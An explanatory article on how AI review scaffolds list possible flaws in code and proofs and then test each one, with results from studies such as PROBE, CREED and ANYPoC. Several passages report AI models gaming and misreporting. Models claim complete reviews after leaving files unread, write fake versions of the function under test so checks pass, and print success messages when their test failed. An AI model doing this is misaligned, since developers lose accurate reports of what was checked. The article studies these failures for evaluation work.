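# Listing possible flaws in code and proofs and testing each one: how AI review scaffolds work and how much they find

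## What it means to list possible flaws and test each one

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, can read computer code or a mathematical proof and point to places that look wrong. These apparent errors may be real or may come from a misreading, and the model's wording rarely shows which. Some review systems therefore work in two stages. The model first lists specific ways the code or proof might be wrong. A separate procedure then tests each one by running the program, comparing its behaviour with a specification, or using a proof assistant, which is software that checks every step of a proof mechanically. The system reports only the flaws that the tests confirm.

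Human experts work in much the same way. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 100 papers, describes security analysts who form a hypothesis, test it with tools and revise their plans based on the result. In an automated system, an ordinary program around the model directs this routine and controls when to call the model, what to show it and what to do with the answer. This program is called the scaffold or, in some papers, the harness.

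Several groups have arrived at the same division of labour under different names. In *Veritas* (2026), a system that looks for memory errors in compiled programs, a component named Discover produces the list, and another named Validator confirms or rejects each item with evidence from running the program. Granberry, Ahrendt and colleagues (2026), in *Bug Finding with Agentic Symbolic Execution*, have a motto for theirs: the model proposes, a solver checks, and a concrete run confirms. (A solver is a program that searches for values satisfying a set of logical conditions.)

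A *flaw* is either a bug in code or a false or unjustified step in a proof. A *vulnerability* is a bug that lets someone breach a program's security.

### One bug, from suspicion to witness

Apache Superset is an open-source web application for exploring data and drawing charts. Its source code includes a short function, `cast_to_num`, that turns a piece of text into a number. After dealing with missing values and with values that are numbers already, the function runs these lines:

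```python
if value.isdigit():
    return int(value)
try:
    return float(value)
except ValueError:
    return None
```

If the text consists of digits, the function converts it to a whole number. Otherwise it tries to convert the text to a decimal number, and if that conversion raises an error, the function catches the error and returns `None`, Python's value for "nothing". According to its documentation, the function returns `None` for any text it cannot convert.

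A careful reader may notice that `int()` is outside the part that catches errors, so the function will crash if `isdigit()` ever accepts a string that `int()` rejects. That suspicion is a *candidate*, a specific, untested claim that a flaw exists at a given place.

One such string is the superscript two in "m²", which `isdigit()` counts as a digit but `int()` rejects. A pseudonymous user, Nonsense (2022), reported the mismatch to Python's bug tracker in *isdigit/isnumeric vs int()*. `int()` needs decimal digits, and Unicode, the standard catalogue of characters, puts the superscript in a different category, as Singaravelan (2019) showed in a comment on *int() and float() should accept any isnumeric() digit*. A stricter test, `isdecimal()`, returns False for the superscript.

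The *check* is the procedure that decides whether to accept the candidate. Here it consists of calling the function on "²" and watching what happens. The call raises an error, so the string "²" is a *witness*, a concrete object that demonstrates the flaw. Security researchers usually call this a "proof of concept". Many functions raise errors by design, so the check also needs a rule for deciding that an error is the wrong outcome. That rule is the *oracle*, and here it comes from the documentation. Granberry and colleagues found this bug by symbolic execution, which runs code on symbols instead of values and uses a solver to find an input that reaches a failure. They report that, for a user, the bug makes a request for chart data fail with status 500, the generic code for a server error.

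A false candidate can sound just as plausible, such as the suspicion that the same function crashes on "1 ", with a trailing space. For that input, `isdigit()` returns False, so the text goes on to `float()`, which returns 1.0. Running the function shows which of the two suspicions is true.

The same terms apply to proofs. Suppose a proof relies on the claim that n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n ≥ 0. The claim holds for every n up to 39, so a reader who tries a few small values will see nothing wrong. At n = 40, the formula gives 1681, which is 41 × 41. The number 40 is the witness, arithmetic is the check, and the definition of a prime is the oracle. Proofs add one difficulty, which is that a step can lack a justification even though its conclusion is true, and then no counterexample exists.

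### What the check can establish

Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ANYPoC*, a system that writes and runs tests for suspected bugs, define the check as a mathematical function. Let S be a system, such as a browser or a database, and let r be a report describing one candidate in it. The validator V takes both and returns a single result:

- V(S, r) = p, if r is valid and a witness p is possible;
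- V(S, r) = ⊥, otherwise.

Here p is something executable that triggers the bug, and ⊥ (read "bottom") stands for no witness.

A witness is much more conclusive than ⊥. Zhao and colleagues assume that a valid witness implies a valid report, but that the reverse does not hold. One call with "²" is therefore enough to confirm the bug in `cast_to_num`. A result of ⊥ can mean that the report was wrong, or that it was right but the check could not confirm it, perhaps because the bug appears only on hardware that the test machine lacks or because the model stopped too early. They explicitly do not aim to prove that a bug does not exist. If a system lists fifty candidates and gets ⊥ for all of them, that is some evidence that the code is sound, but how much depends on how often the check succeeds when a bug is present.

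In *Verify the Verifier*, Sanchez Villalobos, Quinn and colleagues (2026) tested chip designs with a formal verification tool that gives one of three results for each property: proved, violated (with a counterexample), or undecided within the time limit. A proof means the design cannot violate that property in any state it can reach, but it does not cover properties that nobody wrote down.

A witness may also be invalid because the test imitates the program instead of running it, or because the oracle is mistaken. Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues met the second problem on a large scale when they had a model write assertions, formal statements of how the chip must behave, and checked them on designs into which they had inserted bugs. Of the 167 assertions that reached the tool, 86 also failed on the original design, which had no inserted bug. Many encoded a documented requirement that the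 original design does not follow, and others required tighter timing than it has. The researchers could discard all 86 because they had the original for comparison, but an engineer on a real project has no bug-free copy and has to judge each failing assertion by hand.

### Precision, recall and a product

Precision and recall measure how well a review system performs. *Precision* is the share of its reported findings that are real flaws. *Recall* is the share of the flaws in a stated reference set that the system finds.

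In a system that lists and then tests, recall splits into two factors. Call the share of flaws that get onto the list the *listing rate*, and the share of those listed flaws that the check confirms the *confirmation rate*. Then

recall = listing rate × confirmation rate.

Take a program with 20 known flaws and three imaginary systems that review it. All the numbers in this table are invented.

| | Fair list, fair check | Fair list, perfect check | Poor list, perfect check |
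|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws in the reference set | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Flaws on the list | 12 | 12 | 4 |
| Listed flaws that the check confirms | 9 | 12 | 4 |
| False candidates that the check accepts | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Precision | 9/10 = 90% | 12/12 = 100% | 4/4 = 100% |
| Recall | 9/20 = 45% | 12/20 = 60% | 4/20 = 20% |

For the system with the fair list and fair check, the listing rate is 12/20, or 60%, and the confirmation rate is 9/12, or 75%. The 12 cancels when they are multiplied, which gives a recall of 9/20, or 45%. This works whenever every confirmed flaw was on the list first. Because the confirmation rate cannot exceed 100%, recall cannot exceed the listing rate, however good the check is. The system with the poor list never raises a false alarm, but it misses 16 of the 20 flaws, and a user who saw only its four correct reports would have no way of knowing that it had missed any.

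Padding the list with guesses requires more tests and can produce more false reports. If a model adds 1,000 false candidates and the check wrongly accepts 2% of them, the user receives 20 false reports, as many as there are flaws in the whole program.

In the chip study, Sanchez Villalobos and colleagues had a model insert 564 bugs into four components of OpenTitan, an open-source security chip. They kept 68 that changed the design's behaviour, left a trace in the recorded signals and still passed every existing test. Claude Opus 5.5 then compared the signals with the written specification, without seeing the design's source code, and noticed 55 of the 68. Assertions confirmed 41 of those 55. The listing rate was 81%, the confirmation rate 75% and recall 60%. Better assertions could have raised recall to at most 81%. True recall may be somewhat higher than 60%, because some of the undetected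 changes may not violate the specification.

The same researchers also ran the assertion-writing model and the formal tool without the recorded signals, so the model had no list of observed anomalies. Recall fell from 41 to 11 of 68, although the check was as rigorous as before. The model also lost access to an excerpt of the design and wrote its assertions once per design instead of once per bug, but those changes alone probably don't explain the whole drop.

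Both measures depend on the reference set. *PROBE* (Paina, Müller and colleagues, 2026) uses 2,457 bugs that the maintainers of 20 software projects fixed over 18 months. No model's precision against that set exceeded 8.1%. But when a panel of AI judges examined a sample of the findings that matched nothing in the set, it confirmed 84% as real bugs. The low precision mostly reflects real bugs that the maintainers had not fixed, so the 8.1% greatly understates the share of the models' claims that were true.

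### Four things that "coverage" can mean

Claims about AI review often include a figure for coverage, meaning how much the system has searched. "Coverage" has at least four senses, and a system can have high coverage in one sense and low coverage in another.

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos et al., 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files, including a set of mathematical proofs. It counted a file as touched if at least one line unique to it reached the model. The model left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs, and in just over half of those runs it claimed in its final answer to have done a complete review. Even a model that touches every file can skip most of the lines. The record of what the model opened is the only reliable measure of how much it read.

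Coverage can mean the share of code executed. The documentation of `cast_to_num` includes eight worked examples, among them "5", "5.2" and "this is not a string". Together they execute every line of the function, including the faulty one, so coverage in this sense is 100%. But all eight give the right answer, so they don't reveal the bug. On a larger scale, Granberry and colleagues got their symbolic execution tool to run 81% of 5,406 functions, but it explored every path in only 3.6% of them.

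A scaffold can assign each kind of flaw to a separate searcher. Granberry and colleagues used a comparison system with one searcher each for logic errors, edge cases, data integrity and error handling. If no searcher's instructions mention a kind of flaw, the model may not look for it, even in code it has read in full.

**Recall** is the share of known flaws that a review finds. It can be much lower than the share of code the model reads. Paina and colleagues divided each project into small groups of files and showed the model every source file in full, except the tests, but the best run found 20.8% of the reference bugs.

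### Verdicts, second readings and older tools

A simpler way to use a model is to show it a whole file and ask whether the file is correct. Mahmud (2026), in *RTLReviewBench*, asked twelve models this about 228 small chip modules, half of them buggy, without letting them run anything. The best model was right 97.4% of the time, so a bare verdict can be useful. Together, however, the twelve models rejected correct modules 325 times and missed bugs 59 times. A right verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 74% of the buggy modules as buggy but identified the actual defect in only 41%. A candidate flaw names a place and a way of failing, so it can be tested and rejected if it is false, whereas a verdict on a whole file gives a check nothing specific to test.

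Another common design has a second model reread the first one's report and discard doubtful findings. This can filter well. Granberry and colleagues built a comparison system that used such a rereading, without executing any code. They later wrote tests for 1,126 functions named in its surviving reports, and 1,086 of the bugs (96%) reproduced. But rereading only produces more text, as Zhao and colleagues point out, and a developer still has to work out which reports are true. Nobody could have identified the 40 bugs that failed to reproduce before those tests were written.

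Programmers also have two older kinds of tools that need no language model. *Fuzzing* runs a program on many generated inputs and watches for failures, so it can find a witness before anyone has named a candidate. *Static analysis* checks code for defects without running it, using fixed rules or mathematical approximation, and typically produces candidates that still need a witness.

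## How the list of possible flaws is made

Since recall cannot exceed the listing rate, much depends on how a system makes its list. One system can make the list and another can check it. For example, ANYPoC, by Zhao and colleagues, accepts reports from any bug-finding tool. Some lists start from properties or contracts, which state what the code should do, but most start with a model reading the code. The methods differ in how much code the model gets at a time and what it has to look for.

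### One open request

The simplest method is to give a model access to a whole project and ask it to find the bugs. The model decides which files to open, what to look for and when to stop.

Paina and colleagues tried this on the 20 projects in PROBE. Claude Sonnet 5 reported 86 bugs in total, and GPT-5.6 Luna reported 65. Each found less than 1% of the reference bugs. Of these reports, 17% of Sonnet's and 32% of Luna's matched a bug that maintainers fixed, compared with 6% and 7% when a scaffold produced thousands of reports with the same two models.

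Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, also began with open-ended requests and gave them up. According to its *Project Glasswing* (2026), a coding agent pursues one hypothesis at a time, whereas a security researcher works through thousands of narrow questions. The model's context window, the amount of text it can take in at once, also fills up, and findings can get lost when the software condenses earlier material to make room. The company estimates that one session on a 100,000-line project usefully covers perhaps 0.1% of it, but doesn't explain how it got that figure.

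### One session per file or group of files

A scaffold can instead divide the project and start a new session for each part. In PROBE, an ordinary program with no language model in it plans the division. It gives each file f a score:

s(f) = 3c(f) + 0.05l(f) + 0.5n(f)

Here c(f) is the number of functions in other files that call f or that f calls, l(f) is the number of lines in f, and n(f) is the number of functions it defines. One connection to another file therefore counts as much as 60 lines of code. Each of the highest-scoring files gets its own session. The program groups the others by directory and splits any group longer than about 60,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read. This produced 740 sessions for 4,468 files. In each session, the model received the full text of its files, a description of the project and short extracts from connected code.

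The scaffold raised recall about tenfold, mostly by splitting the files among sessions. Sonnet's recall was 0.6% with the open request, 5.3% when each session received only a brief prompt naming its files, and 7.9% with the full scaffold.

Models that work this way seem better at noticing a wrong line than a missing one. Missing branches for inputs the program should support made up 18% of the bugs maintainers fixed, but only 8% of those the models reported. For missing entries in lookup tables, the shares were 5.1% and 0.7%. The models also reported relatively few bugs that appear only on a particular platform or that a person has to see on the screen.

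### One searcher per kind of bug

Cloudflare now divides the work by kind of attack as well as by area of code. In *Build your own vulnerability harness* (2026), the company describes roughly these steps:

1. Several agents (models that can use tools) read the project and describe its structure and the places where an attacker might get in.
2. They add kinds of attack specific to this project to a built-in list of about ten.
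3. The scaffold pairs areas of the code with kinds of attack and gives each pair to a separate searcher, which can compile and run code.
4. A searcher that comes across something outside its task can start another searcher to follow it up.
5. A further agent looks for pairs that have had little attention and adds tasks for them, until new passes stop producing findings.

The last step exists because models drift towards kinds of attack that have already worked. The scaffold also reruns any searcher that reports nothing, on the grounds that a quick, empty result usually means a tool has crashed. Rerunning searches of sound code probably produces false candidates, because Cloudflare also found that a model asked for bugs will report some whether or not the code has any.

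Cloudflare published no controlled comparison with other methods. An earlier version of its scaffold already had one searcher for each kind of attack, but a single run found only about half of the bugs that several runs found together, and these tended to be the simpler ones. Cloudflare doesn't report what share of all bugs the current scaffold finds, because nobody has a complete list of the bugs in its code. Letting the model add kinds of attack helps it find bugs of kinds that nobody listed, but only kinds the model can think of.

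### Patterns from past fixes

A fixed bug is a good clue to others like it. For example, anyone who understands the bug in `cast_to_num` can search other Python projects for code that tests `isdigit()` before calling `int()`, and every match is a possible flaw. Language models can automate this by working out the mistake from a fix and then looking for it elsewhere.

Liu and Böhme (2026), in *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions*, describe two systems by other researchers that draw on past bugs. KNighter turns old fixes into new rules for a static analysis tool. VulInstruct extracts security requirements from past vulnerabilities and gives the model those that seem relevant to the code it is reading. Retrieving the wrong requirements can mislead the model.

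Patterns miss flaws that no general rule describes. Liu and Böhme asked whether an ideal static analysis tool could find each of 50 recent vulnerabilities with a general rule. It could find 29, although for seven of those someone would first have to mark which data is untrusted or which operation is sensitive. They found no such rule for the other 21, because those flaws depended on matters such as who should have permission to do what. This limit applies most clearly to systems like KNighter that produce formal rules. Plain-English requirements, like those VulInstruct uses, could cover some of the 21.

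### Questioning what the developer assumed

If a program checks in one place whether a value is missing, the developer evidently believed it might be. Using the same value elsewhere without a check contradicts that belief. Liu and Böhme trace this idea to 2001 work by Dawson Engler and colleagues, who looked for such contradictions with hand-written templates. Liu and Böhme's system, CREED, uses a language model to look for contradictions of any kind of belief.

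CREED gives the model one function and a single prompt with five steps. The model first identifies what the code does, both in detail and as a whole. For each action, it infers what the developer must have believed. It then judges whether each belief is reasonable by the standards of security practice, and works out when the belief would be false. Finally, it lists the vulnerabilities that would result.

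One of the 50 functions signs users in to a website. It gives the same error message for an unknown user and for a wrong password, so the developer presumably believed that an outsider could not tell the two apart. That belief reflects standard practice, but the function does an extra calculation only when the user exists, so the response time may reveal which names are registered. Another function cancels a payment after checking that the request comes from the right site. This assumes that every user of a site is entitled to cancel every payment on it, which is an unreasonable belief.

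Liu and Böhme tested CREED on these 50 functions, which come from 45 projects in 10 programming languages. All the vulnerabilities became public between September 2025 and March 2026. Every method used Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers used GPT-5.4 to judge whether a finding explained the known vulnerability, then rechecked every match themselves.

| Method | How it makes its list | Known flaws explained, of 50 | Findings | Findings per known flaw |
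|---|---|---|---|---|
| CREED | Questions the developer's beliefs | 39 (78%) | 310 | 7.9 |
| LLM-Thinking | Expert-style prompt with extended reasoning | 34 (68%) | 384 | 11.3 |
| PrimeVul-CoT | Expert-style prompt, reasoning step by step | 27 (54%) | 141 | 5.2 |
| VulTrial | One agent lists, three others debate and filter | 21 (42%) | 69 | 3.3 |
| RepoAudit | Follows data through the code to find memory errors | 1 (2%) | 8 | 8.0 |

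Only two of the 50 flaws were of a type and in a language that RepoAudit handles, so its score is weak evidence of how well it works. The last column is a worst case, because it counts every finding other than the known flaw as a false alarm. When the researchers read CREED's first finding for each function, they found that 37 of the 50 were correct, of which 23 were the known flaw and 14 were other real vulnerabilities. In most of the 13 false findings, code elsewhere in the project already prevented the problem, but CREED could not detect this from the function alone.

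The test also makes all five methods look better than they would on a real project, because every function in it contains a vulnerability. Most functions in a real project do not, so a user would have to read many more findings for each real flaw. CREED reported the known flaw even in the repaired version of six functions, so in those cases the defect itself may not have prompted the report.

When CREED, which filters the list by debate, replaced VulTrial's first agent, the number of findings per known flaw fell to 2.8, but the number of flaws explained also fell, from 39 to 18.

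### Stopping early

A model *stops early* when it ends its search before finding flaws in the code that it would have recognised if it had kept looking.

If a model finds a smaller share of the flaws as their number grows, it may be stopping early. *Beyond Single Bugs* (Pushkar, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) tested for this with files containing one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-32B rewrote 1,000 source files in each of four languages to add flaws from a standard list of 25 kinds. Five models then had to name all the kinds present in each file. The table gives the share they found with one flaw per file and with nine.

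| Model | C | C++ | JavaScript | Python |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94% → 46% | 82% → 45% | 93% → 43% | 51% → 59% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 95% → 45% | 90% → 41% | 96% → 41% | – |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 91% → 39% | 81% → 32% | 92% → 31% | 49% → 49% |
| GPT-4o mini | 90% → 30% | 80% → 24% | 95% → 27% | 55% → 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 70% → 15% | 64% → 18% | 78% → 23% | 47% → 45% |

(The published Python figures for Mistral repeat its C figures digit for digit, apparently by mistake, so the table omits them.)

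In C, C++ and JavaScript, every model's share fell by almost half or more. The models did continue past the first flaw. In C, Llama named an average of 0.9 kinds of flaw when the code had one, 1.9 when it had three, 2.7 when it had five and 4.2 when it had nine. In Python, the share fell between one flaw and three and then rose again, which early stopping alone would not explain.

The study has weaknesses that could produce the same decline. Pushkar and colleagues report no check that the rewriting model inserted every flaw, and inserting nine is harder than inserting one. Any flaw it failed to insert would count as a miss. The files with nine flaws may also contain kinds of flaw that are harder to recognise. Precision was at or near 100% almost throughout, which is surprising for models choosing from 25 kinds and suggests that the scoring may have been more lenient than described.

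The models are also old, from 2024 and 2025. The closest test of current models is Smyth and colleagues' study of file reviews, but it doesn't vary the number of flaws. In that study, the proprietary models sometimes left files unopened even though every collection of files fit in their context windows. A model reported a planted defect 83% of the time when it had read all the lines that reveal the defect, and 2% of the time when it had not.

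### Whether a work list can replace persistence

Scaffolds that divide up the work rest on an argument with four premises:

1. A model that decides for itself when to stop will leave some of the code unexamined.
2. An ordinary program can list all the parts of the code in advance and open a session for each, even if the model would have stopped sooner.
3. A model with only one small part to examine will examine it thoroughly.
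4. A model that examines the right place thoroughly will suspect the flaw there.

If all this is true, a fixed work list finds whatever a tireless reviewer would find.

Strong evidence shows that models leave code unexamined and that dividing the work helps. Smyth and colleagues ran 600 reviews in which the model had to delegate parts of the work to other agents and 600 in which it could not. Delegation raised the share of lines read from 67% to 87%, and the share of planted defects reported from 50% to 70%. The model chose how to divide the work in these reviews. A program can also divide the work without a model, at least by file, as PROBE's planner does. Dividing it by kind of flaw is harder because no complete list of kinds exists.

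Small tasks don't guarantee thorough work. GPT-5.6 Luna went through the same 740 sessions at several levels of reasoning effort, and its persistence within each session made a large difference. It reported 2,027 bugs and found 5.3% of the reference set at the lowest level, compared with 6,636 bugs and 17.3% at the highest.

The weakest premise is that examining code closely leads to the right suspicion. The sign-in function is only about a dozen lines long, and every method in Liu and Böhme's comparison received all of it, but only CREED found the timing flaw. Across all 50 functions, LLM-Thinking raised more suspicions than CREED but explained fewer of the known flaws. Examining the code for longer in the same way would probably have produced more suspicions like these.

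CREED misses flaws too. In three of its 11 misses, the model overlooked the relevant action, and in three others it did not work out the condition under which a belief fails. One of these involved a file-sharing function. To see the flaw, a reviewer has to know that a user who is not allowed to download a file should not be able to share it. That rule is specific to this application, and the model could not have inferred it from the code.

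Smyth and colleagues gave a model a single file containing a defective proof and asked it to sign off on the proof. In some runs the model approved it, and its report restated the faulty step with the condition that the standard argument requires instead of the weaker condition in the file. The model had apparently recognised a familiar argument and described that one instead. A work list would not have helped, because its only item would have been the file that contained the flaw.

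### Telling the two failures apart

A model may miss a flaw because it stopped looking too soon or because it lacked the idea, and its report looks the same in both cases. The easiest way to start telling them apart is to check the record of what the model opened. If the relevant lines never reached the model, it had no chance to suspect the flaw, but if they did, either explanation is still possible.

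Running the same search several times finds more flaws. In PROBE, five runs of Muse Spark 1.3 together found 26.7% of the reference bugs, compared with an average of 15.9% for one run, which suggests that the model can suspect many of the bugs it misses in a single run. Other misses seem to happen because the model doesn't think of the flaw at all. Paina and colleagues found that other models caught only 5% of the bugs that GPT-5.6 Luna missed in each of nine runs. If the other models' finds had been spread at random within each type of bug, the figure would have been 12% to 17%. The models therefore seem to share blind spots, although some of these bugs may be errors in the reference set. The researchers rejected 12 of the 100 reference bugs they sampled.

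Repeated runs cannot sharply separate suspicions a model can raise from those it cannot, because one that arises once in a thousand runs is, in practice, absent. Repetition is also a poor way to find rare flaws. Over ten Luna runs, the last five raised the number of distinct findings from 5,689 to 7,472, but a project has a limited number of bugs, so a growing share of new findings must eventually be false.

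Changing the prompt while keeping the model and code the same tests more directly whether a model missed a flaw because it did not suspect it. The comparison between CREED and the expert-style prompts did this. CREED explained more flaws, so Claude Sonnet 4.6 must have known enough to recognise some that the other prompts had not led it to suspect. If a model still misses a flaw when the prompt names its exact place and kind, the model probably also lacks the knowledge to recognise it.

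Testing for early stopping requires a different experiment. A researcher would plant one flaw alone in a file, confirm that the model reliably finds it, and then add eight others elsewhere in the same file. If the model now misses the original flaw, the reason cannot be that it is unable to think of it. Pushkar and colleagues had nearly the right materials for this experiment, but they report only averages over all the flaws in a file.

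Some misses fit neither description. In one of CREED's misses, every step of the analysis was correct, but the model left the finding out when it compiled its final list. The error was visible only in the intermediate output.

More sessions or repeated runs help a model that stops too soon, but a model that lacks the idea needs a new question, information from outside the code, or a tool that can find a flaw no one has suspected, such as symbolic execution. When Granberry and colleagues asked a model directly for bugs, it found far more than their symbolic execution system did, but it missed a third of the 221 bugs that the system had found. The missed bugs were mostly failures on unusual inputs.

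## Testing a suspected bug by running the program

The most direct way to test a suspected bug is to run the program and try to trigger the bug. This takes an input or script that reaches the relevant code, and an oracle, which is a check that can tell a bug from normal behaviour. Language models write such scripts readily, but many of the scripts demonstrate nothing, so much of the work is checking whether a script really shows the bug.

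### What counts as a demonstration

The simplest oracle is a crash. It suits programs such as browsers and databases, which should never crash, whatever the input, but many bugs don't cause a crash. A program written in C can read past the end of a block of memory and keep running with whatever data is there. To catch this, programmers build the program with a *sanitizer*, a tool that adds checks to memory accesses and stops the program at the first invalid one. Other sanitizers catch other faults, such as numbers that overflow.

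When a program finishes normally but gives a wrong answer, the oracle has to come from somewhere else, such as an official specification. ANYPoC, the system by Zhao and colleagues, found a place where Firefox's JavaScript engine departs from the language standard, in a behaviour that the standard's own test suite doesn't cover. If nobody has written a specification, a model can try to infer one. The oracle can also be another program that does the same job, such as an earlier version or a rival product. If the two outputs differ, at least one program is usually wrong, but two correct programs may also round a number differently or list the same results in another order. The system in *LLM-Powered Silent Bug Fuzzing in Deep Learning Libraries* (2026) looks for bugs that cause no crash, and it tests the oracle too. It assumes that the library is correct and checks whether noise or a mistake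 in the oracle could explain the alarm.

A timing gap can also be evidence of a bug. Firefox speeds up JavaScript by translating code that runs often into machine code. One of ANYPoC's witnesses negates the text "2147483648" 200,000 times, then does the same with "42". The first number is one above the maximum for the number format the machine code uses, so Firefox falls back to its slower interpreter every time. Both loops gave correct answers, but the first took 165 milliseconds and the second took 5.

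### An analyser, a generator and a checker

In ANYPoC, three agents handle each candidate in turn.

The *analyser* reads the report and the code. It works out what would cause the bug, what the consequence would be and which oracle would reveal it, and it rejects reports that are plainly wrong. According to one report on Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly code, copying zero bytes from a null pointer (an address that refers to nothing) breaks the rules of the Rust language. The analyser confirmed that the code does this, then compared two versions of Rust's documentation and found that the rule had changed, so the report was false. Running the program could not easily have settled this, because the question was what Rust permits.

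The *generator* then writes a witness. It can search the code, run commands and use a debugger, and it revises the witness until the bug appears or it gives up. Zhao and colleagues found that generators sometimes stopped without having run the witness properly, so a second prompt makes the generator run it again and save the logs.

The *checker* receives the report, the witness and the logs, but not the generator's reasoning. It first decides what signal would show the bug, such as a sanitizer error. Then it copies the witness into a fresh workspace, runs it and looks for that signal. It is instructed to trust its own run over the saved logs. In one case, the suspected bug was that a program cut a 64-bit number down to 32 bits and might overflow. The checker chose a sanitizer error as the signal, ran the witness with several settings, saw no such error and rejected the witness. It also rejects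 witnesses that depend on conditions no real user or attacker would meet.

The fresh workspace rules out leftover files and settings as the cause of the result. Hiding the generator's reasoning from the checker makes it less likely to repeat the generator's mistakes, but it still can. In the main test of ANYPoC, the same model served as both generator and checker, so both could misunderstand the code in the same way.

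ANYPoC also keeps notes on how to build, run and debug each program, and later generators can consult them. When the analyser was switched off, the version that uses Claude produced valid witnesses for 65 of 96 real bugs with these notes and 56 without them.

### The test on 192 reports

Most existing collections of bug reports contain only real bugs, so they can't be used to measure how often a system accepts a false report. Zhao and colleagues assembled 96 real and 96 false reports about seven programs, including Chromium, Firefox and SQLite. Half of each group came from their own AI bug finder, and half from other people's reports in the projects' bug trackers.

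The researchers ran ANYPoC with two models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, and compared it with two general coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, running the same models. Each system had to produce a witness or report that it could not. They then judged every witness by hand.

| | Claude Code | ANYPoC, Claude version | Codex | ANYPoC, Codex version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real bugs with a valid witness, of 96 | 43 | 62 | 47 | 61 |
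| – reported by the AI bug finder, of 48 | 26 | 38 | 23 | 35 |
| – reported by people, of 48 | 17 | 24 | 24 | 26 |
| Real bugs with an invalid witness, of 96 | 51 | 6 | 40 | 2 |
| False reports accepted, of 96 | 92 | 14 | 82 | 4 |
| – reported by the AI bug finder, of 48 | 47 | 6 | 42 | 3 |
| – reported by people, of 48 | 45 | 8 | 40 | 1 |
| Average cost per report | $2.42 | $5.02 | $1.26 | $2.61 |

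The plain coding agents rarely rejected a report. They produced witnesses for most of the false reports, and about half of their witnesses for real bugs were also invalid. ANYPoC costs about twice as much per report, but plain agents still do worse on the same budget. Two runs of Claude Code cost $4.67 per report and produced 366 witnesses, which included at least one valid witness for 56 of the real bugs. ANYPoC's Claude version produced 82 witnesses, 62 of them valid, so a person would have far less to read.

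The *false acceptance rate*, the share of false candidates that a check accepts, was 15% for the Claude version and 4% for the Codex version. The *false rejection rate*, the share of real bugs that a check fails to confirm, was more than a third for both versions (34 of 96 for Claude and 35 of 96 for Codex).

Most of these losses probably happen because witnesses are hard to write. When the researchers switched the analyser off, the Claude version confirmed only three more real bugs. The analyser, which reads the code and its documentation, rejected on average 72% of the false reports that ANYPoC caught, before any test was run. The generator rejected 21% and the checker 7%.

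The results on the AI bug finder's reports probably make ANYPoC look better than it is. The researchers drew the 48 false reports at random from those ANYPoC had already rejected, which excluded any false report it had wrongly accepted. The 48 real ones came from the same bug hunt, in which the researchers relied on ANYPoC to identify real bugs, so they probably describe bugs that ANYPoC is good at confirming.

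The human-written reports have neither problem. On these reports, the Claude version confirmed only half of the real bugs and accepted 17% of the false reports. The Codex version confirmed 54% of the real bugs and accepted 2% of the false reports. People may also report bugs that are harder to reproduce, so selection may not explain the whole difference.

### How a false report gets a witness

A witness can seem to confirm a bug report that is false. Zhao and colleagues found witnesses that imitated the suspect code in a separate program and never called the real code. Others called internal functions in unrealistic ways or failed with an error unrelated to the report.

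In *PoC-Gym*, Gezgin, Das and colleagues (2026) studied such failures with 20 known vulnerabilities in Java projects. In 60 of their runs, a witness passed if it finished without an error and printed a success message. The prompt told the model to print the message only after confirming that the attack had worked. Of the 60 witnesses, 52 passed, but only 22 of those reached the vulnerable code.

In another 278 runs, the witness also had to reach a place that static analysis had linked to the vulnerability. Of these, 64 passed, and 43 of those reached the vulnerable code. The stricter test reduced the share of passing witnesses that missed the vulnerable code from 58% to 33%. Some of the 43 may still be invalid, because a program can run faulty code without triggering the fault.

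One of the failed witnesses contained its own insecure routine for unpacking archives and attacked that. Another printed a success message even if its own test had failed. A third was supposed to create a file by exploiting a flaw, but created it through a normal, permitted request. *Understanding Gaps in LLM Pipelines Towards Scalable Fuzzing Harness Generation* (2025) describes a similar trick, in which models wrote fake versions of the function under test so that their code would pass validation. A short program can catch this by rejecting any test that defines a function with the target's name.

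A witness can also trigger a real effect in a program other than the one being tested. In *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested 200 "skills", add-on packages of code and instructions for AI agents, that static analysis had flagged. They placed a harmless test command in text that an agent would process and watched whether the command ran. It ran with 97 of the skills, but 56 of those did not have the suspected flaw. In almost every case, the agent's own command line had run the test command before the skill started. When the researchers repeated the 97 tests without the command line, the test command ran in only 10 skills, and all 10 had the flaw.

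### When real bugs are rare

Zhao and colleagues also used ANYPoC to look for new bugs in 12 large programs. Their bug finder, which searches for repeats of past mistakes, produced about 2,700 candidates, most of them wrong or duplicates. With ANYPoC's help, three of the researchers reduced these to 121 new bugs. Developers confirmed 108 of them, fixed 92 and added 46 of the witnesses to their projects' tests. This is strong evidence that the method can find real bugs in heavily tested software. But the researchers don't say how many false findings they had to discard by hand after ANYPoC accepted them.

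The measured error rates allow a rough estimate. If 5% of the 2,700 candidates are real, there are 135 real bugs and 2,565 false candidates. The 5% is an assumption, though the 121 new bugs alone make up 4.5% of the candidates.

| | Claude version | Codex version |
|---|---|---|
| Real bugs confirmed | 135 × 62/96 ≈ 87 | 135 × 61/96 ≈ 86 |
| False candidates accepted | 2,565 × 14/96 ≈ 374 | 2,565 × 4/96 ≈ 107 |
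| Share of accepted candidates that are false | 374/461 ≈ 81% | 107/193 ≈ 55% |

With the Claude version, about four in five "confirmed" bugs would be false, even though the check rejects 85% of false candidates, because false candidates far outnumber real ones. If the calculation uses only the results on human-written reports, the false share is 86% for the Claude version and 42% for the Codex version. The Codex figure is very uncertain because it is based on a single false acceptance.

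The same calculation works for any check. Let a be its confirmation rate and b its false acceptance rate. Then

odds that an accepted candidate is real = odds before the check × a/b.

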